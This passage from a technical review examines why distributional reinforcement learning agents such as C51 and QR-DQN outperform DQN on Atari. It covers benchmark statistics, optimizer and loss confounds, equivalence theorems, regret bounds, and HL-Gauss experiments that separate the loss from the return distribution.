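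Such games dominate the means of the other agents too. Five of the 57 games (Demon Attack, Atlantis, Gopher, Q\*bert and Assault) account for about half of QR-DQN's original mean of 915%. QR-DQN scored 572,510 points on Q\*bert and C51 scored 23,784, a gap that produces about a third of QR-DQN's lead over C51 in the mean.

C51's results with unreliable controls show that a mean across games can be far from the result on a typical game. Bellemare and colleagues had the emulator reject the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time, then measured scores on a scale where random play was 0% and DQN was 100%. C51's mean improvement over DQN was 126%, but its median improvement was 21.5%.

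The median has a different weakness. With 57 games, it is the 29th-highest score, so an agent could score zero on 28 games without lowering it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) instead. It pools the normalized scores from every run of every game, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

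Suppose two runs on each of four games give normalized scores of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.5, 4 and 50. The mean is 7.24, almost entirely because of the last score. The median is 0.9, and the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle four scores, is 0.95. If the top score doubled to 100, the mean would rise to 13.5 and the IQM would stay the same. But the IQM also ignores real progress in the top quarter of scores, where some of the benefit of learning a distribution may lie.

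All of these averages are unreliable without enough training runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on a shorter benchmark of 26 Atari games. They concluded that reliable medians would require roughly 50 to 100 runs per game, whereas most published results on that benchmark used three or five. Even with 100 runs, repeating the experiment could change an algorithm's median by 20%. Scores on the shorter benchmark may vary more than scores after 200 million frames, but C51's headline result came from a single run.

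Agarwal and colleagues also advised reporting a confidence interval with every average. Researchers compute the interval by repeatedly resampling their runs at random within each game and measuring how much the average varies. Some later work follows this advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified Atari games, reports the IQM with 95% confidence intervals.

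### DQN with a newer optimizer

C51 and QR-DQN both used Adam, while DQN used RMSProp. The original comparisons took their DQN scores from an earlier paper, so DQN did not have the benefit of Adam.

Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated several agents, including a DQN trained with Adam, on 55 Atari games. They used five runs per game for both this DQN and C51. Researchers had generally considered C51 much better than DQN, but the two agents' confidence intervals overlapped substantially. So did their performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score.

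Overlapping intervals do not show that two agents are equally good. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a proper test would compute an interval for the difference between them. With five runs per game, C51 could still have a moderate advantage over DQN, but its original lead is not a fair measure of what learning a distribution adds.

The loss matters as well. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) compared DQN's Huber loss with MSE under both Adam and RMSProp on 60 Atari games, with five runs each. Adam with MSE did better than the original combination of RMSProp and Huber on the great majority of games, but with RMSProp, Huber tended to do better than MSE. The best loss therefore depends on the optimizer, and when an experiment changes both, the result can't be attributed to either one alone.

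Other changes can also close the gap without modeling the distribution. Munchausen DQN (2020) adds a term to the reward that is larger when the policy already favored the chosen action. Obando-Ceron and Castro report that Munchausen DQN outperforms C51, although it predicts only the mean return. Adding the same term to IQN improved that agent too, and the combination set a new record on the Atari benchmark.

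### Results in smaller environments

Training an agent on one Atari game takes about five days on a single graphics processor, so few researchers can do many runs. Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the Rainbow experiments on tasks that take much less computing time. Every agent in these tests used the Adam optimizer. Four of the tasks were classic control problems: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar). These took at most two hours per run, which allowed 100 runs of each agent. Another five tasks, with ten runs each, came from MinAtar, which reduces Atari games to a 10-by-10 grid.

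Combining all six components still gave the best agent overall, as in the original study. The distributional part was less consistent:

| Comparison | Environments | Effect of learning a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| C51 added to DQN | Acrobot, MinAtar Freeway | Lower performance |
| C51 removed from Rainbow | MountainCar, MinAtar Seaquest | Higher performance without it, at least at times |
| Agents with and without a distribution | LunarLander | Apparently necessary for good performance |

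Seaquest was one of C51's greatest successes on full Atari, with a score of 266,434 against DQN's 5,861. In the MinAtar version, Rainbow sometimes did better without the distribution, so the benefit does not depend only on the rules of the game. MinAtar's simpler images make useful features easier to learn, and the contrast therefore fits the explanation that predicting a distribution improves the features. However, the two versions also differ in network size and length of training.

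The type of distribution mattered too. When Obando-Ceron and Castro replaced C51 with QR-DQN's quantiles inside Rainbow, performance fell on the control problems but rose on most of the MinAtar games. IQN's quantiles gave a similar pattern. Only the MinAtar agents used convolutional networks, which process images, and the two researchers suggested that quantiles may help more in such networks.

The loss had a large effect here as well. Switching DQN from the Huber loss to MSE improved it in all nine environments, and in some of them plain DQN with MSE beat the full Rainbow agent.

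### Use in recent agents

Researchers still use distributional methods years after the benchmark results that introduced them. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) trains its critic with a categorical head, and *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) uses quantile regression to learn a value function from a fixed set of recorded experience. C51 also remains a standard reference. *Plasticine* (2025), a software library for studying how networks lose the ability to keep learning, sets out C51's equations.

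Adoption on this scale suggests that the methods are useful in practice, but it is little help in explaining why. A developer can choose a categorical critic because it trains stably, whether or not it predicts the shape of the distribution accurately.

### Separating the changes

C51 and QR-DQN each differ from the DQN baseline in several ways:

| | DQN | C51 | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for each action | One value | 51 probabilities | 200 quantiles |
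| Loss | Squared error with clipped gradients | Cross-entropy | Quantile Huber loss |
| Target | One number | Distribution over bins from −10 to 10 | 200 values with no fixed range |
| Optimizer | RMSProp | Adam | Adam |
| Settings tuned for the comparison | None | Range of bins, one Adam setting | Number of quantiles, learning rate, one Adam setting |

The researchers tuned the settings in the last row on five of the 57 games. The tuning was modest, but DQN's published scores did not benefit from an equivalent search.

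In a more controlled experiment in the 2017 paper, Bellemare and colleagues trained C51 with different numbers of bins on the five tuning games, keeping the type of loss and the optimizer the same. Performance rose with every increase, and the 51-bin version beat DQN on all five games. This suggests that something about the finer output helps, beyond the switch to Adam. But adding bins also changes the classification problem, with more outputs and different gradients, so the result does not show that the agent benefits from knowing the distribution's shape.

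The benchmarks show that the output layer, loss, target and optimizer settings together improved performance, but they cannot show which of these caused the improvement.

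## Theorems on when learning a distribution changes the result

The Atari agents differed from DQN in several ways at once, but a proof can isolate the effect of learning a distribution. In 2019, Lyle and colleagues proved that in several simple settings, a learner that predicts distributions always has the same means as one that predicts only means. Other researchers later proved that learning a distribution can help, though with different loss functions and under stronger assumptions.

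### Two learners with the same experience

In the method, which Lyle and colleagues call coupled updates, two learners start with equal means and receive the same steps, each consisting of a state *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r*, the next state *s′* and the next action *a′*. The two update rules are expectation-equivalent if the means stay equal for every start with equal means and every sequence of steps.

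The simplest case is a table with one entry per state and action. The mean learner uses SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that builds its target from the next action actually taken. With step size α, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big)$$

The distributional learner mixes whole distributions in the same proportions. It keeps a share 1 − α of its old prediction and gives the remaining share to the distribution of *r* + γ*Z*(*s′*, *a′*). The mean of a mixture is the mixture of the means, so

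$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{\text{new}}(s,a)] = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[Z(s,a)] + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Z(s',a')]\big)$$

If the means equal the *Q* values before the step, the right-hand side is the SARSA update, so they are still equal afterwards. By induction, they stay equal at every later step.

Adding C51's projection does not change the result if the bins cover every possible return, because the projection then preserves the mean. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the bins would have to run from −100 to 100. C51's bins run from −10 to 10, so the Atari agent does not meet this condition.

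The three-bin example from earlier illustrates the equality. The prediction was (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), with a mean of 4.5. C51's target was (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and the two-hot target was (0, 0.9, 0.1), both with a mean of 5.5. Moving the prediction a tenth of the way toward each target gives (0.22, 0.64, 0.14) and (0.18, 0.72, 0.10). Both have a mean of 4.6, and SARSA would also move a value of 4.5 to 4.6. With a softmax and cross-entropy, the mean moved to 4.48 for C51's target and 4.52 for the two-hot target. The equality therefore depends on the update rule, not only on storing predictions in a table.

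The result also holds when the learners choose their own actions. As long as their mean estimates agree, an ε-greedy rule with the same random draws picks the same action for both, so both continue through the same steps.

Lyle and colleagues also proved equality for linear function approximation. Here a list of features φ describes each state and action, and every prediction is a weighted sum of the features. The distributional learner predicts the cumulative probabilities *F*(*z*₁), *F*(*z*₂) and so on up to the last bin, *z*ₖ. The proof needs these conditions:

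- The learner minimizes the squared Cramér distance to its target and takes the gradient with respect to the cumulative probabilities.
- The bins are evenly spaced and cover the targets.
- The predicted probabilities sum to 1, although some may be negative.
- Both learners use the same step size, for bins that are 1 apart.

With that spacing, the mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = z_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} F(z_i)$$

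which is linear in the cumulative probabilities. Each of them moves by α times its own error times the features. Adding these changes up gives α times the error in the mean times the features, which is the ordinary update for a value function.

In these settings, the equality rules out several explanations for the success of distributional methods. Learning a distribution does not reduce the variance of the value estimates, because both learners produce the same means on every run. It does not help the agent pick better actions or switch less often between actions with similar values, because equal means lead to the same choices. It also does not make learning with linear features more stable.

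### Where the equality breaks

Even a small change to the gradient can make the distributional learner's mean differ from the mean learner's estimate. Suppose the bins are 0, 1 and 2, the prediction gives each a probability of 1/3, and the target puts half its probability on 0 and half on 2. Both means are 1, so a mean learner would not change its estimate. The gradient of the squared Cramér distance with respect to the individual probabilities is (0, 1/3, 0). A step of size α lowers the middle probability by α/3 and leaves the other two unchanged. The mean falls to 1 − α/3, and the probabilities no longer sum to 1. Rescaling them would restore the mean in this symmetric example, but not in general.

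Lyle and colleagues tested both kinds of gradient on a 12-by-12 grid. With the same random seed, the version that used cumulative probabilities performed identically to Q-learning. The version that used individual probabilities did better on some seeds and worse on others. On a chain of three states, this second version at first performed as well as Q-learning but later took poor routes more often. Some of its predicted probabilities were also negative.

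A nonlinear output breaks the equality even when the gradient is taken correctly. In Lyle and colleagues' example, the bins are −1, 0 and 1, the prediction is again uniform, and the target puts all probability on 0, so both means are 0. The network produces each cumulative probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1. The two sigmoids receive features of different sizes, so one gradient step moves the two cumulative probabilities by different amounts, and the predicted mean shifts from 0 to about −0.05.

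This proves that a network can make the two learners differ, but not that the difference is an improvement. In both counterexamples, the mean already equaled the target's mean, and the update moved it away.

### CartPole and Acrobot

Lyle and colleagues tested simplified agents on pole balancing (CartPole) and Acrobot, two of the control tasks described earlier, to see which kind of function approximation matters. The agents turned the raw state into Fourier features, which are cosine waves of different frequencies, and learned only a linear layer on top. One agent predicted the mean with squared error, like DQN. Another used a softmax and cross-entropy, like C51. A third, called S51, predicted a distribution without a softmax and minimized the squared Cramér distance. It had one version for each kind of gradient. Each agent used the step size that worked best for it.

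With 624 features on CartPole, more than enough to represent the value function, the DQN-style agent learned faster than all the distributional agents, and its lead was larger on Acrobot. The S51 version with the gradient on individual probabilities was clearly the worst. According to the theorem, the version with the gradient on cumulative probabilities should have matched DQN, but it learned more slowly. Lyle and colleagues attributed this gap to its initial predictions, which did not sum to 1.

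Reducing the number of features hurt the distributional agents more than the DQN-style agent, which could still do both tasks with second-order features (80 on CartPole). The distributional agents performed poorly when they had too few features.

The ranking changed when Lyle and colleagues replaced the fixed features with a two-layer neural network trained together with the output layer. The C51-style agent generally learned faster than the DQN-style one, although both reached the same final level. On CartPole, every agent used the Adam optimizer because DQN often diverged with plain gradient descent. They concluded that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the earlier layers and from C51's softmax.

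The experiment does not separate those two causes. S51 had the same trainable layers as C51 and also predicted a distribution, but it did worse on CartPole and much worse on Acrobot. So predicting a distribution with a deep network was not enough, and the output and loss also mattered. The Acrobot result may also depend on the setup, since Obando-Ceron and Castro found over 100 runs that adding C51 to DQN lowered performance on that task.

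### Faster learning when the best policy costs little

An advantage does appear when the question is how much data a learner needs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, studied agents that minimize a total cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, instead of maximizing a return. An agent's regret after *K* episodes is the total expected cost of its policies minus what the best policy would have cost. A standard guarantee grows with √*K*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee in the 2023 paper is

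$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim H\sqrt{K\,V^{*}\,d\,\beta} + H^2 d\,\beta$$

Here *V*\* is the expected cost of the best policy, *H* is the number of steps in an episode, and β grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate distributions. The eluder dimension *d* measures how often the agent can meet situations that its past data did not prepare it for. Researchers call this a small-loss or first-order bound because it shrinks as *V*\* does. With *K* = 10,000 episodes and *V*\* = 0.01, the square root of *KV*\* is 10, whereas the square root of *K* is 100.

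The algorithm keeps every candidate distribution whose likelihood on the data is close to the highest. It picks the most optimistic of these and takes the actions with the lowest mean cost. Like C51, it uses only the means to choose actions. Wang and colleagues point out that the algorithm essentially becomes C51 if it is simplified to use ε-greedy exploration, a store of past steps and fixed bins. The proof does not cover this simplified version, and running the original algorithm exactly is computationally intractable in general.

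The key assumption is distributional Bellman completeness. If the set of candidates contains a prediction for the next step, it must also contain the exact result of applying the distributional Bellman update to that prediction. This is stronger than the corresponding assumption for means. The full theorem also multiplies the second term by 18,000. Because regret cannot exceed 1 per episode, the bound is uninformative until well after 18,000 episodes. The theorem describes how regret scales and does not predict scores.

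### How much of the gain comes from the loss

The small-loss gain does not require learning a distribution. The evidence comes partly from contextual bandits, one-step problems in which an agent sees a context, picks an action and observes only that action's cost. An earlier bandit algorithm, FastCB, has a guarantee with the same dependence on the best achievable cost and the number of actions, although it predicts only the mean. FastCB trains with binary cross-entropy, which treats a predicted mean *ŷ* between 0 and 1 as if it were a probability:

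$$\ell(\hat y, y) = -y\ln\hat y - (1-y)\ln(1-\hat y)$$

*The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) compares this loss with squared error and with fitting a whole distribution by maximum likelihood. The table shows how fast the learned policy's extra cost falls as the number of samples *n* grows.

| What the learner fits | Worst case | Best policy costs almost nothing | Costs vary very little |
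|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, squared error | 1/√*n* | 1/√*n* | 1/√*n* |
| Mean, binary cross-entropy | 1/√*n* | 1/*n* | 1/√*n* |
| Distribution, maximum likelihood | 1/√*n* | 1/*n* | 1/*n* |

They prove that the slow rate for squared error can actually occur, using a construction by Foster and Krishnamurthy. With 10,000 samples, one context is common and the other appears about once. In the common context, action A costs 0.0000125 on average and action B always costs 0.00125, so A is better. In the rare context, A costs 0 or 1 with equal chance, and B always costs 0.5. The learner sees the costs of both actions and has to choose between a correct predictor and one that puts A's cost at 0.0025 in the common context and 0 in the rare one.

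About one time in six, the rare context appears exactly once, A costs 0 there, and A never costs anything in the common context. The total losses on A are then:

| | Correct predictor | Wrong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.82 | 25 |

Squared error selects the wrong predictor because one noisy sample outweighs thousands of small errors. The learner then chooses B in the common context, and its expected cost is about twenty times the minimum. Binary cross-entropy selects the correct predictor because it heavily penalizes predicting 0.0025 for a cost that is nearly always 0.

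Changing the loss function is therefore enough to get the faster rate when the best policy has a low cost, and the survey extends this result from one-step problems to reinforcement learning. In the 2023 bandit experiments, however, the distributional algorithm also beat FastCB on all three tasks, which were pricing houses, rating insurance risks and classifying images. Wang and colleagues say their theory cannot fully explain this difference.

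### Faster learning when returns vary little

The gain in the last column of the table requires more than a change from squared error to binary cross-entropy. Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024), in *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, proved that the same distributional algorithm satisfies a second-order bound, which depends on the variance of the total cost:

$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim H\sqrt{d\,\beta \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}\big(Z^{\pi_k}\big)} + H^{2.5} d\,\beta$$

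Here $Z^{\pi_k}$ is the random total cost of the policy that the agent follows in episode *k*. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is never larger than its mean, so this bound implies a small-loss bound with a worse constant. It can also be much stronger than the small-loss bound. If each policy's total cost is deterministic and the lowest is 0.5, the small-loss bound still grows with √*K*, but the variance is zero and only the slowly growing second term of this bound remains.

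Learning a distribution helps most when outcomes have little randomness. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent does not know in advance that outcomes are nearly certain. A learner that fits distributions can learn this from the data and then rely more heavily on each observation.

They proved a similar bound for offline learning, where the agent receives a fixed set of *N* recorded steps. The gap between the learned policy and any comparison policy scales with

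$$H\sqrt{\frac{C\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)\,\beta}{N}} + \frac{H^{2.5}\,C\,\beta}{N}$$

where *Z* is the comparison policy's total cost and *C* measures how poorly the data cover what that policy does. A policy with predictable costs is therefore easier to match even when the data cover it badly.

The experiments in the 2024 paper are weaker evidence. The distributional algorithm had a lower average cost than a squared-error version on all three bandit tasks: 0.683 against 0.708 on house prices, 0.248 against 0.287 on insurance, and 0.862 against 0.890 on images. But with only three runs, the reported standard errors were 0.051 to 0.061, larger than any of the differences.

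The theorems also do not show that a second-order bound requires learning a distribution. Algorithms that weight a regression on the mean by estimated variance achieve such bounds in some tabular and linear problems. The survey by Wang and colleagues also cites a bandit result by Pacchiano that needs only a correct model of the mean.

The survey's lower bound for binary cross-entropy is open to the same doubt. It uses one action that always costs 0.5 and another that costs 0 or 1, with a mean slightly above 0.5. If the sample contains more zeros than ones, the learner chooses a predictor that rates the two actions as equal, and it may pick the worse one. A learner that fitted distributions by maximum likelihood and then compared their means could make the same mistake, because the likelihood of zeros and ones depends only on their mean. The guarantee for this distributional learner allows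 for the mistake by including the variance of the policy it chooses, not just that of the best policy.

These bounds are compatible with the equivalence results because they concern different learners and losses. If a one-step learner has a separate set of unrestricted bins for each context and action, maximum likelihood sets each probability to the observed frequency, so the predicted mean is the sample average, as with squared error. The advantage in the example with 10,000 samples arises because choosing a predictor for one context also fixes the prediction for the other, so the loss determines how the learner trades off errors between them. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm also uses likelihood to decide what to explore, which can change the data it collects.

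The candidates in these theorems could in principle be neural networks, but the proofs assume that the learner can find the best candidate and that the set of candidates is complete in the sense above. Nobody has established either assumption for the networks that play Atari. Wang and colleagues infer from the success of distributional agents that the stronger conditions probably hold in practice, but that success could have other causes.

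### Quantile learning in a table

Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, found an advantage even without shared features. They compared ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates one mean per state, with a tabular version of the quantile learning in QR-DQN. Both learners evaluate a fixed policy. The quantile learner stores *m* values θ₁(*s*), …, θₘ(*s*) per state and updates each by

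$$\theta_i(s) \leftarrow \theta_i(s) + \alpha\Big(\tau_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[r+\gamma\theta_j(s') < \theta_i(s)\big]\Big)$$

The sum counts how many of the targets lie below the current value, and τᵢ is the fraction that should lie below it. The learner's estimate of the mean return is the average of its *m* values. Because the update uses only the direction of each error, no value moves by more than α in one step. A TD update grows with the error, so a single extreme reward can distort the estimate.

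The price is some bias. TD converges to the true mean, but a quantile summary can shift it, as in the train example. For rewards between *R*ₘᵢₙ and *R*ₘₐₓ, Rowland and colleagues proved that the error at convergence is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{2m(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.9 and 128 quantiles, this is about 0.39, on returns between 0 and 10. The bias vanishes as the number of quantiles *m* grows, if the rewards have finite means. In practice, a few dozen quantiles were usually enough.

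The researchers tested both learners in nine small environments, which combined three kinds of transitions with three kinds of rewards. They ran each setting 1,000 times and tried a range of learning rates. After 1,000 updates, the quantile learner had the lower mean squared error in every environment with random transitions, even when the rewards were fixed. With fixed transitions and fixed rewards, TD was far better, because with a learning rate of 1 it can copy each target exactly. As they added more noise to that environment's rewards, the quantile learner improved steadily relative to TD. Its advantage was substantial for rewards with infinite variance.

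Another test separates the effect of the update's form from the effect of what the learner predicts. A modified learner used the same kind of quantile update but built its targets from the mean prediction for the next state instead of the individual quantiles. Like a two-hot head, it could represent the randomness of the next step but not of later ones. It generally did worse than the full quantile learner, and in several random environments it did worse than TD.

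In the environment with fixed transitions and Gaussian reward noise, neither quantile method is biased, so the gap between them must come from noise in the updates. Near convergence, the modified learner's updates often had several times the variance of the full learner's, because it compares each value with a single target, whereas the full learner averages over *m* comparisons. This is direct evidence that predicting the full return distribution can improve an estimate of the mean even without a neural network.

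The finding is consistent with the proof that distributional learning does not reduce variance, because that proof applies only to pairs of learners whose means stay equal, and the quantile update does not keep them equal. Lyle and colleagues had listed quantile methods among the cases they did not cover.

It is less certain that the effect explains QR-DQN's scores, because DQN's gradient clipping already limits the influence of large errors. TD also did better in deterministic environments, and the Atari emulator is deterministic, although returns still vary from the agent's point of view.

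### Splitting C51's loss into two parts

Another line of work looks for the benefit inside C51's cross-entropy loss. *Interpreting Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes that the target distribution *p* is a mixture of a spike δ at its mean, with weight 1 − ε, and a remainder μ:

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta + \varepsilon\,\mu$$

Cross-entropy, written *H*(*p*, *q*) for a target *p* and a prediction *q*, is linear in the target. Dividing the loss by 1 − ε therefore gives

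$$H(\delta, q) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H(\mu, q)$$

Minimizing *H*(δ, *q*) pushes the prediction to put its probability at the mean. Minimizing *H*(μ, *q*) pulls the prediction towards the rest of the distribution, so this term acts as a regularizer that keeps the network from fitting the main target too narrowly.

For example, a target of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) on bins at 0, 5 and 10 has a mean of 5. It splits into a spike at 5 with weight 0.4 and a remainder of (0.5, 0, 0.5) with weight 0.6. An even chance of 0 or 10 also has a mean of 5, but it has no probability at 5, so splitting off a spike there would leave a remainder with negative probability at 5. The split therefore works only for distributions with some probability at the mean. The 2021 paper treats the split as always possible, but the same group acknowledged in later work that it restricts the class of distributions.

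The decomposition is exact for the distributions that allow it, but it does not show that the regularizer improves learning. The mean term is a cross-entropy, unlike DQN's squared error, so the split compares training on a full distribution with training on a single number under the same type of loss. It leaves out the effect of changing from squared error to cross-entropy. The paper also argues that the regularizer encourages exploration of actions with widely spread returns, but its convergence theorem covers a modified algorithm that includes the regularizer in the policy's objective, whereas C51 uses its loss only to train predictions.

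### Smaller and steadier gradients

*How Does Value Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?* (Sun, Jiang and Kong, 2022) uses the same decomposition to study the optimization explanation. Sun, Jiang and Kong analyzed a softmax over *k* bins whose raw outputs are linear in the features, where the feature vector has length at most *l*. They proved that the cross-entropy loss for this model is convex and that its gradient has length at most *kl*. The squared-error gradient has no fixed limit because it grows with the error.

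With C51's settings, this bound would not show an advantage for cross-entropy. It allows a cross-entropy gradient of length 51*l* with 51 bins. The squared-error gradient is at most 20*l* on the paper's scale, because two values between −10 and 10 differ by at most 20. A tighter bound does favor cross-entropy. Its gradient on the raw outputs is the difference between two probability vectors. That difference has length at most √2, so the full gradient cannot exceed √2 *l*.

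Sun and colleagues also showed that training is stable when a single data point changes. If the learner takes *T* sufficiently small gradient steps on *n* samples, replacing one sample changes the expected loss by at most 4*kT*/*n*. The result assumes a fixed target network, so it does not cover how the targets change at each refresh.

Another theorem concerns how many steps training takes to reach a gradient smaller than τ. With the full distribution, the number is proportional to 1/τ², whereas the guarantee for the spike alone is proportional to 1/τ⁴. The faster rate requires the gradients from the remainder μ to have low variance relative to those from the spike. The permitted ratio shrinks in proportion to τ, so the condition is harder to meet when more precision is required. If the condition fails, training may stop improving before it reaches the required precision.

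For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Sun and colleagues trained actor-critic agents, which learn a policy alongside a critic, on eight simulated robot-control tasks with five runs each. They compared an ordinary critic with critics based on C51 and IQN. Both distributional critics had smaller gradients than the ordinary one on all eight tasks. Agents with the IQN critic also performed better on all eight, but those with the C51 critic did worse on Humanoid, Walker2d and Reacher, so smaller gradients did not guarantee better control. Sun and colleagues suggest that C51 approximated the return distributions poorly on those three tasks, but they could not measure the variance ratio precisely enough to test this.

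## Experiments that separate the loss from the distribution

HL-Gauss can separate the effect of C51's loss from that of its return distribution. It keeps C51's output layer and loss but builds its target from the single number that DQN would use. An agent trained with HL-Gauss should therefore do no better than DQN if C51's gain comes from the return distribution, but should keep the gain if it comes from the loss.

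### HL-Gauss against C51, two-hot and MSE

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN with four different losses on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames, with five runs per game. Every agent used the Adam optimizer, and the baseline used MSE instead of DQN's original clipped loss, so it was stronger than the DQN that C51 was compared with in 2017. The emulator used sticky actions, meaning that at each step it had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

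| Agent | Output layer | Loss | What the target represents | Rank by interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HL-Gauss | Probabilities over bins | Cross-entropy | One number, spread over about six bins | 1 |
| C51 | Probabilities over bins | Cross-entropy | The return distribution | 2 |
| DQN with MSE | One value | MSE | One number | 3 |
| Two-hot | Probabilities over bins | Cross-entropy | One number, split over two bins | 4 |

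HL-Gauss beat MSE on about three quarters of the games, and on half of them its score was at least 10% higher. Because it also beat C51 without learning the return distribution, Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the loss matters more to C51's success than the distribution does.

Two-hot complicates this conclusion. It has the same loss and output layer as the top two agents but did worse than MSE, so cross-entropy is not enough by itself. Two-hot is also the closest match to C51. Both agents used 51 bins from −10 to 10, the same learning rate and the same rule for splitting a value between neighboring bins. They differ in that C51 builds its target from the next state's whole distribution instead of just the mean, and C51 did better. Taken alone, this comparison suggests that learning the return distribution helps.

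Farebrother and colleagues attribute two-hot's poor result to its narrow targets. On this view, C51 benefits because a return distribution covers many bins, and a Gaussian target provides the same benefit more effectively. This is plausible because much of C51's spread may not reflect real randomness in the return. Each update splits values between bins, which widens the distribution slightly. If the moved values land at random positions between the bins, this widening builds up over a long game to a standard deviation of about 1.2, or three bins, even when the return is certain. HL-Gauss normally uses a standard deviation of three quarters of a bin. A more direct test would add Gaussian smoothing to C51's targets and compare that agent with HL-Gauss, so that only the return distribution differed.

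The comparison with MSE also confounds the loss with the learning rate. C51 and two-hot used a rate of 0.00025, four times that of the MSE agent. Two-hot did not outperform MSE even with the higher rate, but the rate may have helped the other cross-entropy agents.

The offline experiment used 17 games with three runs each. The agents learned from a tenth of the experience recorded from earlier DQN agents and collected none of their own. They used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions the earlier agents did not take. HL-Gauss again did best, and C51 came second. Both stayed stable, while the MSE agent got worse as training continued. Two-hot was more stable than MSE but trailed the other two cross-entropy agents.

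### Larger networks

Enlarging a value network often makes it worse, unlike enlarging a language model. Farebrother and colleagues tested whether the loss is part of the reason:

- On 20 Atari games, they replaced one layer with a mixture of experts, which is a set of parallel copies of the layer whose outputs the network combines. HL-Gauss scored about 30% higher than MSE however many copies there were, and with a single copy it beat every MSE version.
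- On 63 variants of the game Asteroids, one agent learned all the variants at once. With MSE, performance fell sharply in the larger networks. With HL-Gauss, it rose slightly up to the largest one, which had 44 million parameters.
- On 40 games learned offline by one 80-million-parameter network, HL-Gauss scored about 45% higher than the best earlier result, which came from C51. Each configuration had only one run.
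- On simulated robot grasping, a 60-million-parameter transformer reached a 67% higher peak success rate with HL-Gauss than with MSE.

HL-Gauss also beat MSE for a small language model that played Wordle. These results show that the advantage extends beyond DQN's small network. The 40-game experiment is the most relevant to C51 because HL-Gauss replaced C51 in an existing method while the other design choices stayed the same.

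### The output layer without the loss

A softmax over fixed bins keeps the predicted value within the range of the bins, which could stabilize training under any loss. To test this, Farebrother and colleagues kept the softmax output but trained its mean with MSE. They found no gain over ordinary MSE, either online or offline, so the categorical head alone is not enough to produce the improvement. The result is also evidence against the limited range as the cause, because this agent had one too.

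The test does not show that the head contributes nothing when combined with cross-entropy, because softmax and MSE work poorly together. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability of bin $z_i$, $Q$ the predicted mean and $y$ the target. For half the squared error, the gradient on the raw output for bin *i* is

$$(Q-y)\,p_i\,(z_i-Q)$$

The factor $p_i$ makes this gradient small wherever the network assigns little probability. Suppose the bins are 0, 5 and 10, the network assigns them probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, and the target is 10. The gradient on the raw output for bin 10 has size 0.1 with MSE and 1.0 with cross-entropy. A confidently wrong network therefore learns slowly under MSE, even though its error is almost as large as possible.

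### The width of the bump

HL-Gauss might beat two-hot because a wider target prevents overfitting, as label smoothing does in ordinary classification. Another possible reason is that neighboring bins represent similar returns, so what the network learns about one value carries over to nearby values.

Farebrother and colleagues tested HL-Gauss on 13 games with 21, 51, 101 and 201 bins, varying the bump's standard deviation from a quarter of a bin to two bins. Many widths beat two-hot, which is consistent with less overfitting. But the best width, measured in units of return, seemed to be about the same whatever the number of bins. If less overfitting were the only benefit, the best width should depend on how many bins the bump covers. They conclude that HL-Gauss also benefits from the order of the bins.

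The range of settings tested limits this conclusion. The narrowest bump tested with 21 bins had a standard deviation of 1.2% of the full range of returns, while the widest tested with 201 bins had 1.0%. No width was tested with both, so the sweep cannot show that the same width is best for both. The widths tested with 21, 51 and 101 bins do overlap, between 1.2% and 2.0%. The usual choice, 51 bins with a standard deviation of three quarters of a bin, is in that range at 1.5%.

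### Noisy rewards and sticky actions

Another possible reason for the gain is that cross-entropy fits random errors in the targets less closely than MSE does. In an offline test, Farebrother and colleagues added a random number between 0 and η to every recorded reward, with η set to 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Performance fell with both losses as η increased, but it fell more slowly with HL-Gauss.

This noise is never negative, so it also makes the returns larger. With η at 1, it adds 0.5 to the average reward, and so up to 50 to the return at the agents' discount of 0.99. Part of the MSE agent's decline may therefore reflect larger targets instead of noisier ones. Zero-mean noise would have separated the two effects.

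In the other test, Farebrother and colleagues made the emulator deterministic by turning off sticky actions on all 60 games. The main text of their preprint says that HL-Gauss beats MSE with sticky actions and roughly equals it without them, but the figure caption says that HL-Gauss beats MSE only when the game is deterministic. The caption must be wrong, because HL-Gauss beat MSE in the main 60-game comparison, which used sticky actions.

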